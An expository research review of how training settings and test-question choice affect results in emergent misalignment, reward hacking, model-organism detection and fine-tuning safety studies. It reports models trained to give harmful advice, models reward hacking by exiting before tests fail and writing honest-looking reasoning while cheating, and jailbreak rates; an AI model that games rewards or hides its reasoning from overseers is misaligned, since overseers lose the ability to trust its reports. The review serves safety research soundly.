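The effect was weaker in Gemma. When Turner and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter, it needed three epochs to reach 10%. They also looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce the effect, since a small change is easier to analyse. They put a single rank-1 adapter on a matrix in the middle of Qwen-14B and raised the learning rate and the scale.

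| Model and training | Settings | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, all weights | One epoch | Up to 36% |
| Gemma-3-12B, all weights | Three epochs | 10% |
| Qwen-14B, one rank-1 adapter | Higher learning rate and scale | 9.5% (sports), 16% (medical), 21.5% (financial) |

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reused the rank-1 recipe in *An Emergent Mirage* and reported its learning rate as 2 × 10⁻⁵ and its α as 256. For their own rank-32 adapters, they used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and an α of 64. The multiplier α/r is therefore 256 for rank 1 and 2 for rank 32. The rank-1 adapter has far fewer trainable parameters and acts on only one matrix, so the larger multiplier doesn't mean that it changed the model 128 times as much. But someone had to change the usual settings to get the rank-1 ones.

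The results support the claims that a single rank-1 adapter can make Qwen-14B broadly misaligned and that Gemma can become misaligned too. Over 99.5% of the rank-1 models' answers were coherent, so the high settings hadn't simply broken the model. But the rates don't show how often emergent misalignment would occur by default. A company that trained Gemma on flawed data for one epoch would probably see a misalignment rate below 10%, and the 21.5% rate for the rank-1 adapter depends on a learning rate and scale that the researchers raised to induce misalignment.

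It is also unclear which model family is more prone to the effect. Gemma gave less than a third as many misaligned answers as Qwen despite training for three times as many epochs, but it may have learned less from each epoch. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that claims about which data cause the most misalignment often overlook simple settings such as the learning rate. In most of their runs on Qwen and Phi-4 models, misalignment rose as training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried on one dataset produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss.

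A model can therefore seem resistant only because it has learned less of the bad advice. Training losses aren't directly comparable between models with different vocabularies, so a fairer test would be to train Gemma and Qwen until both give bad medical advice equally often, then compare their answers to unrelated questions.

### What later studies did with the extra epochs

Saxena kept the three epochs for Gemma and used one for Qwen and Llama. Every harmful training example included an instruction to answer inside certain tags, and Saxena tested whether the models would misbehave only when a question included that instruction. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the instruction and 0.0% without it. The figures were 13.0% and 0.2% for Llama, and 12.2% and 1.0% for Gemma. Gemma's extra epochs don't weaken this finding, because each pair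 of figures comes from a single trained model.

They do matter to anyone who compares the families. After training on sports advice, Gemma's rate with the instruction was 26.25%, Qwen's was 25% and Llama's was 8.75%. Gemma appears to be three times as prone as Llama, but it also had three times as many epochs. (All the rates for sports and financial advice are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each comes from 80 answers. If so, Gemma and Qwen differ by one answer.)

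Many researchers adjust the training to suit the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) produced emergent misalignment by training models of 7 to 20 billion parameters for two epochs and models of 70 billion for seven, with a lower learning rate for the larger models to keep training stable. By contrast, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports one set of adapter settings: rank 32, α of 64, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and one epoch. Fixed settings make it easier to compare datasets on one model, but they don't guarantee a fair comparison between models, because the same learning rate may suit one model and be too low for another.

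The number of epochs can also determine whether a defence seems to work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a defence that penalises changes to certain internal features during training. It worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned with further training. A higher average learning rate in the first epoch can't explain this, because the longer runs stayed at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ and the one-epoch runs averaged the same, falling steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. Researchers who stopped after one epoch could have truthfully reported that the defence prevented misalignment, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the effect was temporary.

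### A sweep over adapter rank

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggested that low-rank adapters themselves might cause emergent misalignment. A small adapter may lack the capacity to learn the skill of writing insecure code, so training may instead strengthen a general trait the model already has, such as malice. If so, misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank, because a very small adapter couldn't learn much of anything and a very large one could learn the skill without strengthening the trait.

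Cundy tested this on the Qwen coding model with 18 ranks from 2 to 512 and three random seeds for each. As rank increased, the model got steadily better at predicting held-out insecure code. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

Publishing results for all 18 ranks is much more informative than reporting only rank 50, and the shape is more convincing because the prediction came before the sweep. But the rates are only about 2%. If each rank had 1,200 answers and a true rate of 2%, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points, and the highest of the 18 measured rates would average about 2.7%. Most of the effect also came from two questions, one about making "a quick buck" and one offering to grant the model a wish. Other questions showed different patterns or almost no misalignment.

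Several other things changed along with rank. Above rank 192, Cundy stored the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which could explain part of the fall at high ranks. Models that had learned the task better also answered in code more often. The judge tends to score code as incoherent, and incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. If α stays fixed, the multiplier α/r also falls as the rank rises. Cundy acknowledges that the results are noisy and that misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little. The sweep is good evidence that the misalignment rate varies with the adapter set-up, but only weak evidence that rank is the cause.

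### Misalignment from reward hacking

Models can also become misaligned through reinforcement learning, in which they try tasks and receive a reward for success. Sometimes a model learns to reward hack, or get the reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks became misaligned on unrelated tests. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

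One of their settings was the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

where R is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at zero, the model can change as much as the reward encourages.

Golechha and colleagues trained four models with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The models learned to cheat at most values, but the penalty changed the reasoning they wrote. With β at 0.02, Olmo models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. Without the penalty, they reasoned more openly about cheating and showed more misalignment. If the researchers had tried only 0.02, they could have concluded that reward hacking causes little misalignment, and they might never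 have noticed the misleading reasoning if they had tried only 0.

The evidence that the penalty reduces misalignment is mixed. In one sweep on Olmo-32B, the highest overall rate was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with β at 0.1. But the rates for Olmo-7B were 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β at 0.02. Random variation between runs can be much larger than these differences. In a different set-up, two Olmo-7B runs with the same settings but different seeds tried to frame a colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. Golechha and colleagues warn that they haven't tested enough seeds to be sure of the penalty's effect on reasoning. They add that misalignment may be harder to detect when a model hides its reasoning, so the penalty might lower the measured rate more than the true one.

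They made several other choices after seeing results. They fixed β at zero for later experiments because earlier ones had worked best at that value, and for most runs they hand-picked a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just after cheating peaked. They also replaced the original judges with a stricter one and dropped two of the six evaluations, which didn't suit open models. The overall rates still appear to be averages over six evaluations. For Olmo-7B without a penalty, the remaining four gave 2.1%, 3.0%, 1.0% and 18.0%. These average 6.0%, but the reported rate is 4.0%, which is their total divided by six.

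Golechha and colleagues report these choices openly, along with the larger models, harder problems and different hints they tried in order to get more misalignment. Most of this searching favoured a high rate, so their failure to find consistently high rates is more convincing than a failure at one setting would be. They suggested that more varied opportunities to cheat might produce a stronger effect. Three months later, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a diverse set of coding tasks that allowed cheating (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*). Both models reliably learned to cheat and also cheated on new kinds of tasks, but neither became severely misaligned, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough.

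### Which questions count

The choice of test questions may affect the rate of misaligned answers as much as any training setting. In the online discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner and colleagues, a critic argued that the headline rates depend on which questions were selected. Betley and colleagues had reported a rate of 20% for GPT-4o on the eight questions they featured, but 5.7% on a set they had chosen in advance. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests had a rate of 5.2% on the same set. The critic also argued that Turner and colleagues got higher rates partly by making the training data more like the test, since both now consisted of people asking for advice in plain English.

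On the questions specified in advance, GPT-4o's rate was not zero, but it was more than two thirds below the 20% on the selected questions, so selection clearly affects how large the effect appears. Qwen's rate was 4% to 5% on both sets, so selecting the questions hadn't inflated it. The compliant model scored about the same as the model trained on insecure code on the questions specified in advance, which raises doubt about whether that training has any special effect on those questions.

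Soligo, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that the disagreement is mostly about definitions. A model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then advises someone to murder their husband has moved from one subject to another, even if both answers are advice. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), calls the effect robust because its datasets produce it more consistently than earlier ones. The researchers also found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one area, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable when they disturb the model. This helps explain why the effect occurs, but not how often it would occur on questions that nobody had selected.

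Results on larger sets of questions partly support the critic. Zhang and colleagues tested models on the original questions, 1,414 everyday questions, and 320 questions about harmful topics. The original questions in their plain form almost always drew the most misaligned answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 real user prompts was from the average training example in the original model's activations. They had selected prompts to which a small model could give a harmful answer when told to be evil. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, but also published results for the other layers, and the pattern held at many of them.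 The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it would be weaker for individual prompts.

Li and colleagues also tested the critic's point about similarity by changing only the format of the data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Similarity may also help explain why financial advice did so well in the rank-1 experiment, since two of the eight questions, about the quick buck and the wish, invite answers about money. The same two questions produced most of the effect in Cundy's sweep.

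Even the length of the training answers can affect the results. Rao and colleagues trained a misaligned model on good financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

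### Tuning to make models comparable

Tuning can also make a comparison fairer. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way researchers train a model organism affects how easily interpretability methods can detect its hidden behaviour. They trained 61 model organisms from two small open models, giving each one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

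They used seven training methods. Six train a finished model on one of three kinds of data: example answers, documents that describe or imply the quirk, or pairs of answers that teach the model to prefer the one with the quirk. Each kind is used either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. The seventh adds preference pairs with the quirk to the model's original preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. This is probably closer to how a real model would pick up an unintended habit.

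If every method had used the same learning rate and amount of data, some models would have shown their quirk much more often than others, and a stronger quirk is probably easier to detect. Szablewski and colleagues therefore matched the models on behaviour:

1. Measure how often each model shows its quirk on validation prompts where the quirk is relevant.
2. Adjust the learning rate and the amount of training data until the models with the same quirk have similar rates.
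3. Measure the rates again on 435 test prompts.

On the test prompts, most models showed their quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the model from the seventh method. The main exceptions were cake models trained on documents, which were 6 to 7 points lower. Getting the rates this close took very different settings. For the Italian food quirk, the seventh method used 378,301 training examples and a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, while training on documents alone used 224 examples and a learning rate ten times higher. Both models showed the quirk in 11.5% of their answers.

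Szablewski and colleagues chose the settings by how often the quirk appeared, but they reported how easy the quirk was to detect. Their search therefore didn't favour any particular answer, so it doesn't create the problem that tuning for a high misalignment rate does.

Models matched on one measure can still differ in other ways. The submarine models trained on documents had similar rates to the rest, but another language model could often guess their quirk from ordinary answers, without access to their activations. Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The training settings also differ. For Italian food, one preference-trained model was trained on mixed data at ten times the learning rate of the model without mixing, so any difference in how easily they are detected may not come from the mixing.

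### How much detectability varied

One of the detection methods was the logit lens, which converts activations directly into probabilities for the next word. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference in activations between each trained model and the original, and added up the probabilities of words related to the quirk. A higher total means that the quirk is easier to detect. These are the results for the submarine models in the last two layers:

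| Training method | Answers with the quirk | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to original preference training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Later preference training, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Later preference training, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example answers, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Example answers, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the model trained on unmixed example answers is the easiest to detect. Its score is 20 times that of the hardest model, although it shows the quirk slightly less often. At layer 14, the same model is the hardest to detect.

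Other detection methods also gave widely varying results, and the ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, mixing made detection clearly harder in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and left it about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 models by training fresh models on the answers of a model that had been trained to have the quirk or instructed to show it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models that learned from a trained model, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

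A detection method that succeeds on one model organism may therefore fail on another with the same quirk and behaviour. These results come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the scores may vary more or less in larger models. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, and the scores changed little. But the cake quirk was already hard to detect, which left less room for the scores to vary.

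### Detection settings

Szablewski and colleagues scored activation oracles at two layers and both steering and the logit lens at three, then reported the score from each model's best layer. They note that their confidence intervals for activation oracles don't account for this choice. The selection bias is probably small. If the layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of two would exceed the average by 0.56 standard errors and the best of three by 0.85, far too little to explain a twentyfold difference. But an auditor looking for an unknown quirk couldn't choose the best layer this way, because calculating the scores requires knowing the quirk. The reported scores are therefore better for comparing training methods than for estimating how well an auditor would do.

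For steering, the researchers added the average difference in activations back into the model to exaggerate its quirk, then asked another language model to guess the quirk from the resulting text. They scaled the difference by the largest coefficient that kept each model's text coherent, so the coefficient varied between models. To check whether this variation explained the results, they tried giving every model with the same quirk the smallest coefficient chosen for any of them, and then the largest. The smallest tended to lower the high scores, and the largest didn't raise the low ones.

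They take this as support for choosing a coefficient for each model, though they describe the check as limited and informal. The check suggests that the models with low scores weren't just steered too weakly. But the largest coefficient was, by design, too strong for most of the other models to stay coherent, and incoherent text could also hide a quirk. The lower scores with the smallest coefficient also show that part of the gap between models depends on the rule for choosing the coefficient. Publishing each model's score and the coherence of its text at every coefficient would show how large that part is.

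## Learning rate in claims that ordinary fine-tuning does damage

Most people who fine-tune a model train it on harmless examples, such as customers' questions with good answers, and expect it to keep refusing dangerous requests. In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that even this ordinary training makes models less safe. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the result, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after training on Dolly or Alpaca, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers.

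Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on each dataset with five random seeds and tested it on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the trained models complied with substantially more requests than the originals. The amount varied by seed. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama run scored 0.73 for harmfulness and another scored 0.82. (The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the versions without instruction tuning, which would have had less safety training to lose.)

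All these runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Fraser and colleagues note that researchers have generally not explored how the learning rate affects the loss of safety. The results therefore support the claim that ordinary fine-tuning can reduce safety, but many papers make a more general claim.

### How far the weights move

At each training step, the program takes a batch of B examples and computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the weights θ would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way:

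$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t.$$

The learning rate η scales each update to the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by at most roughly η per step. Training on N examples for E epochs with batch size B takes EN/B steps, so a weight can move by at most about ηEN/B over the whole run.

Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one epoch takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight can move by up to 0.018 in those steps. With a batch size of 64, there are 225 steps and the limit is 0.0045. Most weights move much less, because steps in opposite directions cancel and the learning rate usually falls during training.

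Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several small batches before making one update. Researchers use it when a large batch won't fit in memory. Accumulating ten batches of 8 has nearly the same effect as using one batch of 80, so this setting is mostly another way of choosing the batch size.

### Retuning to preserve safety

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training settings caused the damage. They started from the settings Qi and colleagues had used and varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs. They measured the attack success rate on 520 harmful prompts, counting an answer as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

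For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, retuning cut the attack success rate from 15.96% (83 prompts) to 4.62% (24 prompts). On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. Tuning can remove most of an effect as well as produce one, and a researcher who wanted to show that fine-tuning is safe could have reported only the retuned models.

Kim and colleagues also trained two other models on Dolly and tested all three more widely. Each cell gives the percentage with the default settings, then with the retuned ones.

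| Test | Better if | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (AdvBench) | Lower | 15.96 → 4.62 | 63.46 → 13.27 | 49.04 → 18.27 |
| Unsafe instructions (SafetyInstruct) | Lower | 8.6 → 5.0 | 30.6 → 6.2 | 14.9 → 2.0 |
| Toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts) | Lower | 5.66 → 6.37 | 6.84 → 3.54 | 9.43 → 5.66 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Lower | 57.50 → 48.85 | 83.10 → 66.70 | 79.95 → 65.65 |
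| Complex harmless prompts | Higher | 80.48 → 74.76 | 88.57 → 80.00 | 82.86 → 77.62 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Higher | 32.58 → 37.22 | 32.45 → 42.61 | 37.27 → 40.59 |

Retuning helped on most tests, but all three models did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts, and Llama produced slightly more toxic text. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, still worked about half the time on Llama and two thirds of the time on the others. The tables don't include the models' scores from before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the damage remained.

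Kim and colleagues state in the abstract that retuning maintained utility, which they measured with MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. Elsewhere they give the default Dolly model a score of 3.88, with the same attack success rate of 15.96%, and don't explain the difference. The 0.58-point gap between the two default Dolly scores is larger than either change from retuning, so the scores can't reliably show small differences in utility.

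As in the comparison of Gemma and Qwen, a retuned model might look safe only because it has learned less. Kim and colleagues recognised this and trained for more epochs at the gentler settings. But MT-Bench tests general skills that a chat model already has, so a model that had barely changed could still score well. In some runs on Llama-3.2-1B, they used a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁸, so no weight could move by more than about 0.00002 over 900 steps. Testing something the models could learn only from Dolly would show whether they had learned what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

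The choice of data also mattered, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't always do much damage even without retuning. At the default settings, training on 15,000 examples from another harmless dataset, ORCA, gave an attack success rate of 0%, and 50,000 examples gave 0.19%. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained Llama on its own answers, and harmfulness rose much less than it did with the original answers.

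### Which prompts chose the best model

Kim and colleagues don't mention separate validation prompts, so they probably chose the best-tuned model on the same 520 prompts they used to report its attack success rate. With a true rate near 5%, the standard error on 520 prompts is about 1 percentage point. If they had picked the lowest of 22 equally good and independent settings, the reported rate would be about 1.8 points too low on average. The true rate might then be above 6%, still far below 16%. The improvements on SafetyInstruct and WildJailbreak also suggest the effect is real. But the paper doesn't give the best model's settings, so other researchers can't retrain the model to check.

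The settings of the paper's new method are unclear as well. To keep the model close to its starting point, Kim and colleagues maintain a running average of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t=\mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,\theta_t.$$

The experimental setup says that they fixed the momentum weight μ at 0.1. Their comparison of different values has no row for 0.1:

| Momentum weight | Utility | Attack success rate |
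|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 10.19% |
| 0.25 | 4.33 | 2.70% |
| 0.4 | 3.29 | 0.0% |

The row for a momentum weight of 0.25 exactly matches the headline result for Dolly, so that result probably used 0.25, and the paper doesn't explain why its setup lists 0.1. Kim and colleagues recommend the method partly as a way to avoid a compute-intensive search, but someone still has to choose the momentum weight, because at 0.01 the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with good settings. They appear to have chosen it using the same prompts they report results on.

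As written, the formula also can't produce this result. The original weights' share of the average after t steps is μᵗ, which falls below 0.1% after five steps when the momentum weight μ is 0.25, so by then the average would be almost identical to the latest weights. The code presumably does something that the formula leaves out.

### Why moving less might preserve safety

Kim and colleagues argue that this happens because safety depends on the weights staying within a fairly small region, while general ability survives larger changes. When they added random noise to the weights, the model stopped refusing harmful requests before its utility fell much. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further tended to have higher attack success rates.

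The direction in which the weights move seems to matter as well. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety data to get a dangerous and a safe direction in weight space. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked its weights along both. The weights drifted steadily in the dangerous direction and hardly at all in the safe one. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 early in training, when the weights drifted fastest, and then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed.

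If that pattern is general, safety could change very unevenly with learning rate. A small increase might have no effect on one model but cause safety to collapse in another that was already near the edge of its safe region. Results at a single learning rate would then be weak evidence about higher or lower rates.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning forgets

Safety is one of many things a model can lose in fine-tuning. "Catastrophic forgetting" is a drastic loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, lowered general ability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

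A popular explanation is that SFT is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it didn't write. On-policy methods train it on its own answers, which may require smaller changes. One such method is self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2026:

1. The model, acting as a student, writes its own answer to a question.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model, acting as a teacher, sees the same question along with a correct example answer.
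3. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT could learn new tasks without the forgetting they saw in SFT. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of this difference came from the settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose and call software tools, a task named ToolUse, and measured its average score on six tests of earlier abilities. These are averages over three seeds:

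| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | ToolUse | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |

Anyone choosing between the two SFT settings by ToolUse alone would take the higher learning rate, which scored 1.03 points better, a difference of one question out of 97. But the lower rate retained 9.27 more points on earlier abilities. Much of the forgetting was in instruction following, where the score fell from 73 to 40 at the higher rate and to 70 at the lower one.

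This doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Joshi and colleagues struggled to reproduce as much forgetting as Shenfeld and colleagues reported, even when they tuned only for the new task, and they don't know why. In their full sweep of 21 SFT settings, the setting with the best ToolUse score (69.76, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16) also had the best balance of learning and forgetting. Tuning on ToolUse alone would therefore have avoided the worst forgetting in this model if the search was thorough, but not if it covered only the two SFT settings in the table.

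Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated experiments in which Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The new task was either MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or IFEval, a test of instruction following. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the change in earlier abilities, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, earlier setting | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
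|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.34, −33.00 | +12.13, +0.55 | +11.95, −1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.56, −25.92 | +18.16, −1.60 | +21.39, −1.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.32, −24.00 | +6.23, −2.72 | +8.65, −0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.25, −20.77 | +24.61, −3.88 | +21.60, −0.26 |

On MMLU, the model learned more and forgot less with the retuned setting, so the earlier setting was a poor choice however the two are weighed. On IFEval, forgetting much less meant learning slightly less. These results refute the idea that SFT must cause severe forgetting. They are weaker evidence about whether SFT matches GRPO, because Joshi and colleagues found better settings for SFT but ran GRPO only with settings based on the original study. GRPO might also have improved with tuning.

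Kim and colleagues found that larger batches preserved safety, whereas Joshi and colleagues recommend starting with a small batch. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, small batches did no extra harm as long as the learning rate was below the level at which severe forgetting began, and the additional training steps helped the model learn. They also tracked how far the weights moved and found no clear difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. This distance may therefore be a less reliable warning sign than Kim and colleagues' correlation suggests.

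### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by a joint score that counts both what the model gains and what it loses. For a training method A with settings λ, let Δ_L be the change in accuracy on the new task and Δ_R the change in average accuracy on earlier abilities. The joint score is

$$U(A,\lambda)=\Delta_L(A,\lambda)+\Delta_R(A,\lambda).$$

A setting that gains 30 points on the new task and loses 5 points on earlier abilities has a U of 25. They compute U on validation data, choose the setting with the highest U for each method, and report that setting's results on test data. They measure earlier abilities in nine categories, including two safety tests.

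They compared SFT and SDFT on ToolUse, chemistry questions and questions from the US bar exam. The table gives U on the test data when they chose settings by the new task alone and when they chose by U:

| New task | SFT, by new task | SDFT, by new task | SFT, by U | SDFT, by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 28.3 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| ToolUse | 25.8 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | 13.4 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 21.3 |

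On chemistry, the joint rule reduced SDFT's lead from 3.6 points to 0.6, well within the variation between seeds. The rule made no difference on ToolUse. On the bar exam, it increased SDFT's lead from 4.9 points to 7.9, because SDFT had a setting that learned almost as much and forgot less, while SFT had none. After training on bar questions, mathematics scores fell by 19 points with SFT and 2 points with SDFT. Joshi and colleagues describe SFT as competitive on chemistry and ToolUse and accept that SDFT was better on the bar exam.

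The joint rule gives equal weight to the new task and the average of all earlier abilities, which may not suit someone concerned about safety. After SFT on the bar exam, the model's score for handling jailbreaks fell from 21.54 to 10.68. Since this is one of nine categories, the drop lowered U by only 1.2 points. A model could therefore score higher under the joint rule by gaining 2 points on bar questions, even if it lost half its resistance to jailbreaks.

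Another rule sets a limit on forgetting and takes the setting with the largest gain within it. Joshi and colleagues tried limits of 2 and 3 points:

| New task | SFT, limit 2 | SDFT, limit 2 | SFT, limit 3 | SDFT, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| ToolUse | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

On the bar exam, raising the limit on forgetting by one point increased SDFT's lead in new-task gains from 1.3 points to 11.2. On chemistry, SFT led by 3.4 points under the stricter limit and trailed by 0.4 under the looser one. A researcher could therefore favour either method by choosing the limit after seeing the results, even if the same limit applied to both.

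Any rule that counts forgetting requires testing earlier abilities at every setting, which takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a smaller set of tests. On chemistry, they found 23 sets of three test categories that led to the same choices as all nine. They picked one set, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts, and it also led to the same choices as all nine on ToolUse and the bar exam. But only 12 of the 23 sets did this on both tasks, so part of that success may be luck. Choosing a wrong set lost at most 1.4 points of U.

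The choice of tests matters more when none of them require written answers. At the highest learning rate, scores on tasks that require the model to write, such as code, mathematics and refusals, fell by about 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8. A researcher who checked for forgetting only with multiple-choice tests could choose a learning rate that badly damaged the model's ability to refuse.

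### Reusing 97 test questions

Joshi and colleagues kept validation and test data separate for every task except ToolUse, where they used the same 97 questions to choose the settings and to report the score. They explain that splitting so few questions would make the choice too noisy, and that questions from the training data were too different from the test questions to select good settings.

They also argue that the reuse probably didn't affect their conclusions. On the other tasks, they reached the same conclusions whether they chose settings on separate validation data or chose and reported on the full evaluation set. This check is useful, but it covers the tasks where selection bias is smallest, because they have 507 and 1,150 questions. With 97 questions and a score near 70%, the standard error is almost 5 points, more than twice as large as with 507.

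Even so, the reuse has little effect on the comparison. SFT and SDFT both scored 69.76 on ToolUse, and SDFT's small lead in U came from earlier abilities, which Joshi and colleagues measured on separate test data. Selection bias may have inflated the 69.76 itself. They could have estimated the inflation without training more models by repeatedly splitting the 97 questions at random, choosing a setting on one half and scoring it on the other.

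### Under-tuned baselines

Critics call it "baseline nerfing" when a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with an under-tuned older one, but this can happen without any intent to mislead. Researchers who have worked on a method for months have tried many settings for it, often without recording them, and they usually add the baseline near the end of the project.

The clearest evidence comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them and found that many earlier claims of faster training relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Fair sweeps eliminated most of the apparent advantage, and the best alternatives trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

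Fine-tuning methods can benefit from the same mistake. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced PSFT, a version of SFT that limits large updates, and compared methods at two learning rates each. All models trained on mathematics, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Learning rate | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.25 | 8.75 | 73.94 |
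| PSFT | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.38 | 21.98 | 73.03 |
| PSFT | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.50 | 22.92 | 71.32 |
| SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.08 | 23.02 | 54.42 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.25 | 22.50 | 68.87 |

PSFT at 3 × 10⁻⁶ kept 16.9 more points of instruction following than SFT at the higher learning rate, but only 2.5 more than SFT at the lower rate. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced its score by less than one point on either mathematics test. PSFT still did best overall, but most of its apparent advantage on instruction following came from SFT's learning rate. This closely matches what Joshi and colleagues found on ToolUse.

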